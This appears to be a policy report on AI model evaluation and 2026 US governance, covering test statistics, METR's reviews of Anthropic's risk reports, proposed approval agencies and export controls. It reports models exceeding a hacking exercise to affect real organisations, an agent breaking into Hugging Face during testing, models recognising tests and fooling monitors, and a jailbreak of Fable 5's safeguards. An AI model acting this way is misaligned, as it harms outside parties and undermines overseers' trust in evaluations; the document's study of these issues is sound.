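Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 300 clean attempts, the bound is 1%. To lower it to 1 in 10,000, the examiner needs about 30,000.

If a single attempt succeeds, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, or roughly 1 in 6,300 for 30,000 attempts. If Tarnbrook repairs the fault, the count should start again because the repaired model is a new version. Even the stricter bound of 1 in 10,000 may be too weak for a popular product, since a million such attempts a year would produce 100 successes at that rate.

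Tests of complicated tasks usually involve far fewer runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with the model's cyber safeguards off and internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. If the runs were independent, the underlying rate could be between about 10% and 36%, which is enough to establish a serious problem. But if the model had stayed within the exercise in all 43 runs, the examiner could have ruled out only rates above about 7%.

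The attempts may not be independent, because test writers often produce many variants of a few scenarios. Suppose the 30,000 attempts on Tarn 2 consist of 50 scenarios with 600 variants each. If all the variants of a scenario succeed or fail together, the examiner has only 50 independent results, and the bound is 6%. A weaker correlation also raises the bound considerably. The usual correction for clustered samples divides *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of variants per scenario and *r* is the correlation between them. If *r* is only 0.1, the 30,000 attempts are equivalent to about 490 independent ones, and the bound is around 1 in 160.

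The attempts also aren't a sample of real use, because attackers look for whatever works and then repeat it. If Tarnbrook's examiner sends 30,000 direct requests and none succeeds, that result is no evidence about the split-up attack, which might work every time. Separately, if the program that grades the answers misses half of the successful attacks, the true bound is twice the calculated one.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which assesses the dangers of the company's own models, lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. More tests of the same kind would not help, since the model could recognise those too.

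### What METR could and could not establish about Anthropic

In that report, Anthropic concluded that as of 15 July 2026 the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. It argued, among other things, that the models were unlikely to be good at acting covertly and very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment that affected their behaviour generally.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained material missing from the public one, and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage but did neither, and METR changed no conclusions when the company checked the draft.

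METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. However, the reviewers attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reliably have detected a higher risk. A developer cannot take much comfort from this verdict, because the main reason for it weakens as the developer's models improve.

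Some of METR's objections were about measurement. Anthropic had used a test of covert abilities to judge whether a model could evade the monitoring of its internal use. As 春夏冬 recounts, METR thought the test a poor measure of this, partly because it didn't cover persuading the monitor that a harmful action was legitimate. Models had used such tactics in later incidents. After reading the private report's examples of worrying behaviour and of how the monitoring had responded, the reviewers thought the monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested, and that two routes to sabotaging safety research were riskier than it suggested. They recommended attacking the whole monitoring system to find its weaknesses, and asked Anthropic to publish four of the withheld items.

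An outside examiner can agree with a developer's conclusion but find the evidence for it inadequate, which a simple pass would not show. METR did this in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February report on whether models could automate research. Anthropic had relied on a survey of 16 staff because existing tests had become too easy to settle the matter, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no", and it judged the evidence inadequate. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because newer evidence, including its own tests, pointed the same way.

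METR received much more non-public data for the August report's section on the same subject. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. The public statement was accurate, so a check only for false statements would have passed it.

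### Evaluators inside the company

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. METR wrote its October misalignment review under older terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents the new access as a way for outsiders to examine confidential evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. OpenAI followed in November with agreements described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

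| Terms | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Who has access | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| What they can see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk team sees, with exceptions such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | What each assessor needs for an agreed scope |
| Can the company stop publication? | No | No, but it can request a delay |
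| What can the company remove? | Information in categories defined beforehand; Anthropic decides what falls within them | Confidential information |

Anthropic gives one team a broad view, which should help when a problem involves several departments. OpenAI's four assessors bring different methods, but they could miss a fault that none of their separate scopes covers. The term "confidential information" also sounds broader than a list of categories fixed in advance. How much these differences matter will depend on how the companies use their powers. Anthropic still had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment of research acceleration that METR published on 5 November, and it redacted heavily, saying that it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster.

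METR has some protection against misuse of the power to redact. According to 春夏冬, METR may say publicly what access it received and whether it considers a redaction justified. Anthropic's other evaluators have narrower access, and those in the lowest of three tiers need the company's approval to publish.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with banking, where supervisors place resident examiners in the largest banks. But a bank examiner works for a public authority and has legal powers, whereas METR is there because Anthropic agreed to a contract. Kalkar and colleagues worry that evaluation on a developer's terms will come to seem normal and serve the developer more than the public. METR's reviews show that an invited evaluator can be blunt, but they cannot show whether a developer would invite it back after a finding that threatened a major release.

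### Which claims an examiner can certify now

A certificate is only as reliable as the method behind it. Brundage and colleagues ask auditors to protect two kinds of validity. A test has construct validity if it measures the quality it is supposed to measure, and METR complained that the covert-abilities test did not. It has ecological validity if its results carry over to real conditions. An examiner who tests Tarn 2 on tidy, single requests may learn little about how it responds to users who work at an attack for a week.

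Researchers can test an examination method by planting a known flaw in a model and seeing whether examiners find it, as Marks and colleagues did. This measures how often examiners find planted flaws, but flaws that arise by accident in training may be harder to find.

| Tarnbrook's claim | What an examiner could certify now |
|---|---|
| "We ran every test that our safety framework requires." | Yes, from test records and interviews |
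| "Our filter covered all users last month, including contractors." | Yes, if the examiner can establish that the logs are complete |
| "Tarn 2 resisted these 5,000 attacks." | Yes, for the version and attacks tested |
| "Fewer than 1 in 10,000 real attacks will succeed." | No, because nobody can draw a representative sample of future attackers |
| "Tarn 2 has no hidden aims." | No; there is no validated method for showing their absence |
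| "We have concealed nothing important." | No; this would require the unfinished methods of AAL-4 |

Examiners can test for some everyday harms with existing methods. They can measure whether the recruitment firm's ranking treats comparable applicants differently, if the firm supplies its data and someone has decided what counts as fair. Effects that develop through long use are harder to test. Kalkar and colleagues cite research finding that most evaluations test what text models can do and neglect their effects on people and society.

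The claim that a developer's catastrophic risk is "low" combines several of these uncertain judgements. An examiner can certify that Tarnbrook assessed the risk, that the figures in the assessment match its records and that it disclosed the known weaknesses. Whether the risk is low remains a matter of expert opinion, and the examiner should publish that opinion with its reasons and doubts.

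## Should a government agency approve frontier models before release?

An agency with the power to approve models has to decide even when it cannot tell whether a model's risk is low, whereas an outside examiner can report that uncertainty and leave the decision to others. If the agency waited for proof of safety, it would never approve anything. The rules therefore need to specify how much evidence is enough, how long the agency may take, and what happens if it misses the deadline.

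### How approval would work

Suppose Congress had created an approval agency before Tarnbrook finished Tarn 2. The law would have had to define which models needed approval. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), covers developers that have begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. In a policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a lower compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but only for companies that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Both documents note that developers may need less and less computation to produce a dangerous model, and both suggest eventually basing the threshold on what models can do.

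The agency would also need a rule for updates, because a developer may change a model every few weeks. It could borrow Anthropic's test for when a developer must publish new safety documentation. Tarnbrook would have to apply again only if a new version was materially more capable in a dangerous field than its earlier models, or had materially weaker safeguards.

Tarnbrook would submit the model, its own test results and a description of the safeguards and intended uses. The agency's examiners would repeat some of the tests and devise others. They could draw on classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computers, which OpenAI listed as government strengths in a June 2026 policy blueprint. Khan (2026) critiques that blueprint in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Khan agrees that these are strengths but notes that the security clearances and data-sharing arrangements needed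 to use them do not yet exist in usable form.

The agency could then approve Tarn 2, refuse it with reasons, or approve it with conditions. Having found the split-up attack, it might let Tarnbrook sell the model only to vetted security firms while the company repairs the filter, and require it to report serious incidents within 15 days. Tarnbrook could appeal the decision in court. Judges usually check whether an agency followed the law and had reasonable evidence, rather than repeating its technical analysis. The appeal would have to be fast, because a ruling after 18 months could come too late to help if the model was already obsolete.

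The agency could also suspend its approval after release if someone discovered a new attack, and Tarnbrook would then switch the model off on its own servers. That would not work if Tarnbrook had published the weights, because other people would be running copies on their own machines. For an open-weight model, the agency can fully enforce only the decision it makes before release.

### The drug analogy

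The usual precedent for this procedure is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, which contained a poisonous solvent, killed about a hundred Americans. No law had required the manufacturer to test it for safety. In 1938 Congress made companies submit evidence of safety before they sold a new drug, but an application took effect automatically if the FDA did not object in time, normally within 60 days. In 1960 and 1961 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the review period. In other countries thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. In 1962 Congress abolished automatic approval and also required evidence that a drug worked.

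Andrew Tutt applied this model to software in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). He argued that machine-learning systems resemble drugs because their makers may not fully understand how they work or be able to predict what they will do in a new setting. His proposed agency would classify algorithms by risk, set standards and disclosure rules for many of them, and require approval before sale only for the most dangerous. Tutt wrote before large language models existed, with products such as self-driving cars in mind.

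In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, urged a Senate subcommittee to create an agency that would license the most capable models. Two months later *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues, some of whom worked at leading AI companies, set out the case in more detail. It argued that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a released model, and that capabilities spread quickly. The paper proposed safety standards, a duty to register and report to regulators, and a way to enforce compliance, possibly through licences. It also acknowledged that regulation could slow innovation and that companies could capture the regulator.

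The comparison with FDA drug approval supports putting the burden of proof on AI developers, since they, like drug companies, know more about their products than the public does. The case is arguably stronger for AI in one respect, because a patient can decline a drug, while the victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack never agreed to the risk. But the FDA has an accepted method of testing, which works because a drug has a fixed composition and researchers can try it on people who resemble its future users. Neither is true of a frontier model, so an AI agency could copy the FDA's procedure and still have no test as reliable as a clinical trial.

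### Proposals in Washington

Lawmakers, companies and campaigners made several competing proposals in 2026. Few would require government approval before release. Most would let a developer release a model unless someone intervened.

| Proposal | Who examines | What standard applies | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate draft | Unsettled | A duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks | The government, subject to challenge in federal court |
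| Cantwell framework | Government and third-party testers | Federal safety standards | Unsettled |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No routine examiner | The company must be able to shut its system down | The Department of Homeland Security |
| ARI blueprint | Government examiners | Binding federal minimum standards | Senior officials for 72 hours, then a court |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | No imminent risk above set casualty or damage figures | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
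| OpenAI's June blueprint | CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests AI models | Evaluation of severe risks, with no pass mark | Nobody |

Three senators were negotiating the Senate draft: John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The draft's duty of care would require companies to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks (Rozen, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, 2026). The senators also discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). Tarnbrook could therefore release Tarn 2 on its own judgement, but would have to be ready to defend its decision.

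Much of the dispute was about who should run the tests. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted experts at the national laboratories to do it. She published her own framework on 7 October. Under it, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write the standards, and government and outside testers would examine models continuously. An aide suggested to Roll Call that national security experts should test whether models can help with weapons, while outside testers might be better at detecting whether AI agents deceive their operators. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that the penalties had not been decided and might be criminal as well as civil.

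The AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown in an emergency that the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action that its developer did not intend (Rozen, 2026, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*). A company that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day. The bill covers a system only if training it cost more than $100 million in computing and the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*). Unless earnings from earlier versions count, a new model would be exempt when it first went on sale.

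ARI's blueprint would give the government the largest role. A regulator would set minimum standards for every developer's safety framework and could not lower the level of protection in later revisions. Government examiners would check whether a developer followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough. In an emergency, named officials could immediately halt development, internal use or release. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The regime would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. In September, ARI (2026) and other organisations also asked Senate leaders for binding government standards and more examination before models go into use inside or outside a company.

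Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, sets a much higher bar for intervention. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), an evaluator who found such a risk would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to tell the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model.

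The word "imminent" could make this power hard to use before release. Tarnbrook's examiner might be sure that Tarn 2 would eventually help someone attack a hospital network, but struggle to call the attack imminent when no attacker has the model yet. One option in Anthropic's broader June framework would let an agency act if an evaluation found a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", or if the evaluator had lacked the time or access to evaluate the model properly.

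OpenAI's June blueprint would require the examination but let the developer decide whether to release the model. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain its response. In September the company called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation" (Shah, 2026, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*). Its requests to Congress included pre-deployment "evaluation gates" (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*), which could mean that a model must pass an evaluation or only that it must undergo one. OpenAI has also endorsed the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that relies on third-party reviews (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

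Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December 2026. The Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, although Lieu hoped to pass it before the session ended. The Senate negotiators had published no text by mid-September (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*) and were still talking a month later. Cantwell and ARI had offered principles but no bill text, and Anthropic's draft had no announced sponsor when it leaked. Bills that do not pass by early January lapse, and sponsors must reintroduce them in the new Congress.

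### Too few examiners and too much delay

Few people can examine a frontier model well, and most of them work for the companies that an agency would regulate. But the number of examinations may be manageable. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers in the United States. If each submitted six major models a year, the agency would have 30 to examine. A team that needed six weeks per model and worked 45 weeks a year could examine seven or eight, so the agency would need four teams. If internal models and large updates tripled the number of examinations, it would need 12. With ten specialists per team, at an assumed cost of $500,000 each, 12 teams would cost $60 million a year. Khan estimates that a draft House bill implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, though CAISI would also have other duties and would have to recruit people whom the companies can pay much more.

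This shortage is a reason to phase approval in, starting with a few kinds of risk, rather than to reject it. Inadequate tests are a deeper problem, because hiring alone does not solve it. Khan notes that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI accelerates its own development. A rule that required proof of safety from these risks would either stop every release or leave the decision to officials' intuition. Without valid tests, approval cannot guarantee safety, but the agency could still enforce a minimum standard by requiring specified tests and safeguards and refusing a model with a demonstrated fault, such as Tarn 2.

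Delaying a release also costs money. Suppose each day of review costs Tarnbrook and its users a total of $10 million, so a 45-day review costs $450 million. To be worthwhile, the review would need at least a 0.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe that would do $50 billion of damage. Reviewing a much more capable model might well meet that test, but reviewing a minor update almost certainly would not. Nobody can estimate the probabilities precisely, but the calculation supports requiring approval only for large changes.

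A deadline would limit delay, but its effect depends on what happens when the agency misses it. OpenAI's blueprint would then let the developer release the model without penalty, much like the American drug law of 1938. Khan objects that this would make the rule weakest when the agency was busiest, and suggests a limited extension instead. Deadlines can also make decisions worse. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that drugs the FDA approved just before its deadlines were more likely to have serious safety problems later, although FDA staff disputed some of the data.

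### Incumbents and capture

The cost of applying for approval favours large companies. If approval cost $20 million, it would take 0.2% of the revenue of a company that earned $10 billion a year and 20% of the revenue of one that earned $100 million. Khan calls such requirements a "tollbooth" for start-ups trying to enter the frontier. This objection is much weaker against a rule that applies only above a threshold than against one that covers every AI system, because a company that can spend $100 million on training can probably afford an examination. The agency could also charge fees in proportion to revenue.

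Capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. CAISI would be particularly at risk because it would probably have to develop its tests with the companies and hire some of their former staff. Khan argues that influence over the tests could last longer than influence over the statute, since whoever defines the benchmark also defines what counts as dangerous. To reduce the risk of capture, ARI proposes rotating examination teams and restricting the movement of staff between examiners and developers. Khan wants the agency to publish its methods, have others validate them and keep the final say over their content.

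Even a strict approval regime can fail, as it did in aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration certified the Boeing 737 MAX, and two of the airliners then crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A House committee's 2020 report criticised the agency for delegating too much of the safety work to Boeing's own employees. But private auditors paid by developers are at least as open to capture as public examiners, so the risk of capture is more a reason to protect an agency's independence than to do without an agency.

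### Political misuse

An agency that can withhold approval has power over a company's income. An official who dislikes Tarnbrook's politics could reward Oxmere with a quick review and keep asking Tarnbrook for more data, without ever issuing a refusal that a court could examine. ARI and Anthropic both try to limit this risk with statutory criteria and judicial review. Anthropic's framework also says an agency should hold equally capable models to the same standard.

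Without an approval law, the government can misuse other powers. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls against two Anthropic models. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that officials at first demanded a guarantee that nobody could circumvent the company's safeguards, which security experts said might be impossible. A clear statute could make such improvised demands less likely. Anthropic's draft would also bar any other part of the executive branch from suspending a model.

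However, strict limits on discretion can make an agency useless. One option in Anthropic's framework would forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of risk. If CAISI found the split-up attack but Tarnbrook's evaluator called the model safe, the agency could do nothing unless it showed that the evaluation was inadequate. ARI's 72-hour order seems a better compromise, because officials can act on what they find but soon have to persuade a judge. The risk of political misuse is a strong argument against a discretionary licence that an agency can withhold indefinitely, but a much weaker one against a power to halt a model briefly.

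### Harm before release

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal evaluation. Broadband Breakfast points out that the Kill Switch Act, introduced two days later, would not clearly have covered the incident, because it excludes structured testing and applies to systems that companies offer to others. Requiring approval before public release would also have come too late, since one of the agent's models had not yet been released.

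Requiring approval before release might even make this problem worse. If Tarnbrook had to wait months for permission to sell Tarn 2, it would have more time to use the model internally, perhaps to develop Tarn 3, while only its own staff watched for trouble. ARI would therefore apply its standards to internal use and require developers to report every quarter on how far they had automated their research. Its plan also includes permanent government oversight of developers' safety practices, similar to bank supervision. An agency could require certain safeguards before a developer gave a very capable model access to its internal systems, though it could hardly approve every experiment. This is the strongest objection to relying on approval at release as the main public safeguard, and improving the application process would not resolve it.

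### Free speech and the limits of agency power

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, a rule that forbids speech until an official permits it. They have not settled whether releasing a model is speech. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that the government could not require the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein to get a licence before publishing encryption source code. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a new decision. In 2001 another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, reasoning that code can be speech but the state may regulate what the code does. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

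Even if releasing a model is speech, some form of advance review could be constitutional. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court accepted such review only under strict conditions. The censor had to act quickly, and to ban a film it had to go to court and carry the burden of proof. The court then had to rule promptly. ARI's emergency order and the court procedure in Anthropic's bill come fairly close to meeting these conditions. An agency that could leave an application unanswered for a year would be much more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge.

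An agency would also need clear authority from Congress. The Supreme Court held in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) that agencies cannot rely on vague statutes for decisions of great economic and political importance, and since 2024 judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. The Commerce Department would therefore have a weak legal basis for a licensing system that relied on its general powers. Congress would have to define the terms of any law authorizing one. OpenAI's blueprint never defines "severe risk", as Khan complains, and a law with the same gap would leave the definition to the courts.

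Open-weight models are the hardest case. The practical argument for a decision before release is strongest for them because nobody can recall them, but publishing weights is also the release that most resembles what Bernstein wanted to do. For a model that runs only on Tarnbrook's servers, the power to stop it quickly would give much of the protection of an approval rule with less delay and less room for favouritism, as long as examiners see the model early enough to know when to use that power.

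## How did the US government come to restrict and clear models in 2026?

Congress had passed no law requiring approval of AI models by the summer of 2026, but the executive branch began deciding who could use the most capable American ones. It combined a voluntary review scheme with export controls, which are meant to keep sensitive goods and know-how from foreign adversaries.

### The order of 2 June

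In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company let only selected organisations use it, so they could repair their own systems first. By June Mythos had found 23,019 issues, including 6,202 of high or critical severity, according to InfoQ (2026).

President Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would then decide which models were "covered frontier models". Officials also had to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government early access to these models. A developer could provide access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to "other trusted partners", whom the government would help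 to choose. The public might therefore wait much longer than 30 days. An earlier version of the order reportedly allowed 90 days, but the administration shortened the period after lobbying, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

The order stated that its section on frontier models did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But this applied only to that section, and another clause preserved agencies' existing powers under other laws. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that a voluntary scheme would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part.

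### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of partners for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the administration, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026).

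At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It was an "is informed" letter, which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses to tell a single company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. Anthropic now needed a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, including foreigners in the United States and its own foreign staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026).

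Americans could still lawfully use both models, but Anthropic switched them off for everyone. It said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to do so to comply with the directive. It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos 5, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported. Fable 5 stayed unavailable until he withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and customers regained access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, although it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company had also promised to tell the government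 about malicious activity, watch for security problems itself and contribute to standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

### OpenAI waits for approval

OpenAI had planned an open launch of its GPT-5.6 models, but on 26 June it gave them only to a small group of partners (20, according to The Stack) whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the government had requested this. It did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", but thought cooperating was the best way to reach a wider release within weeks. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

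### A framework the public cannot read

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline and discussed it with leading AI companies at the White House three days later, but declined to publish it. One official told Axios that even if things were unclassified, that did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

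Outsiders know about the framework mostly from people familiar with the meeting. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that it covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and present national security risks, without clearly defining either term. Developers are to submit models when they are nearly ready for launch, and officials from several agencies will review them. During the review, the company would keep the model in a high-security environment and limit its own employees' access. This would partly address the danger of unsupervised internal use, but only at companies that take part and only while the review lasts.

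Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates against abuses of executive power, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued for it on 1 September. On 30 October the government replied that all 30 records it had found were exempt from disclosure. The records included a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). One of the exemptions the government claimed for this document covers classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August.

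### When is using a model an export?

The directive depended on the claims that the models were technology the department could control and that letting a foreigner use them counted as an export.

For the first, Lutnick cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The department had often sent "is informed" letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, but it had never applied one to every foreigner in the world. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), accepted that the concern about foreign military intelligence had a factual basis, but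 found no precedent for a restriction this broad.

The second claim relies on the concept of a "deemed export". When someone shows controlled design documents to a Canadian engineer in Texas, American law treats the technology as exported to Canada. Lutnick's directive treated a Canadian's typing a question into Fable 5 in much the same way.

Most of the lawyers who wrote about the directive doubted this comparison. The engineer learns the design, but the person using Fable 5 sees only its answer, and the model's weights never leave Anthropic's servers. BIS had concluded in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which would probably have been unnecessary if the controls already covered it.

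One possible reply from the government is that a foreign company could acquire much of a model's technology without seeing the weights, by putting millions of questions to the model and training its own on the answers, a process called distillation. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this is enough, because the rules on deemed exports exclude compiled software, even though a determined engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original source code from it.

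The other reply is that the model's answers might themselves count as controlled technology. Export rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and those items could include equipment and software for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought that some of Fable 5's answers might therefore qualify. This is a better argument, but it would support a ban on dangerous answers more easily than a ban on all use, since most customers never ask for them. The directive's legal basis was strongest for foreign employees with access to the weights and weakest for ordinary customers, who made up nearly everyone it affected.

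### The case for acting fast

David Sacks, the White House's former lead AI adviser, gave the fullest public defence of the directive. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a credible partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that the safeguards could fail badly enough to make a cyber weapon usable. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when it refused.

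If Sacks was right about the danger, there was a good case for shutting down the models before debating the decision. Ordinary rulemaking takes months, and attackers could have used the technique in the meantime. Publishing the evidence might have taught the technique to more attackers. Anthropic could also switch the models back on, so a mistaken shutdown would do less lasting damage than mistakenly leaving them running. Even the Center for American Progress, which opposes the administration's approach, accepts that the action may have been legitimate.

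Anthropic disputed the danger, saying on the day of the directive that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. It later tested the Amazon findings on other models, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, and all of them could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and reproducing one exploit does not rule out that the technique could have produced a worse one. Still, if the result is correct, attackers could have used other models for almost everything the shutdown denied them.

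The government has not published evidence that would settle the matter. At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, denied that the directive was based on a phone call and said it followed a risk evaluation. When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's testing centre, according to S&P Global (2026). But Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own experts had a higher opinion of the product than the directive implied.

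### The critics' case

Critics suspected that the administration was using the June directive to punish Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for spying on Americans, and the Pentagon had designated it a "supply chain risk", a label that threatened its business with government contractors. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated the directive. On 28 August a federal judge found the designation and related sanctions "illegal and baseless", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). The ruling makes the critics' suspicion more reasonable, but it concerned a separate dispute and does not show why Lutnick acted in June. Because the Commerce Department had not published its reasons, it had little with which to rebut the suspicion.

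The shutdown also cut off people who were using the models to find and fix flaws. The European Union had received an offer of access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and lost it within days. EFF, a digital rights group that fought export controls on encryption in the 1990s, objected on free-speech grounds, arguing that restricting software also restricts the exchange of ideas and that export controls are especially open to abuse when officials impose them without clear standards.

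People who otherwise disagree about regulation complained about the secrecy. Nolan quotes Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, who objected to a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime", and Lori Trahan, a Democratic co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, who wanted a civilian agency to do the work in public.

### Five tests

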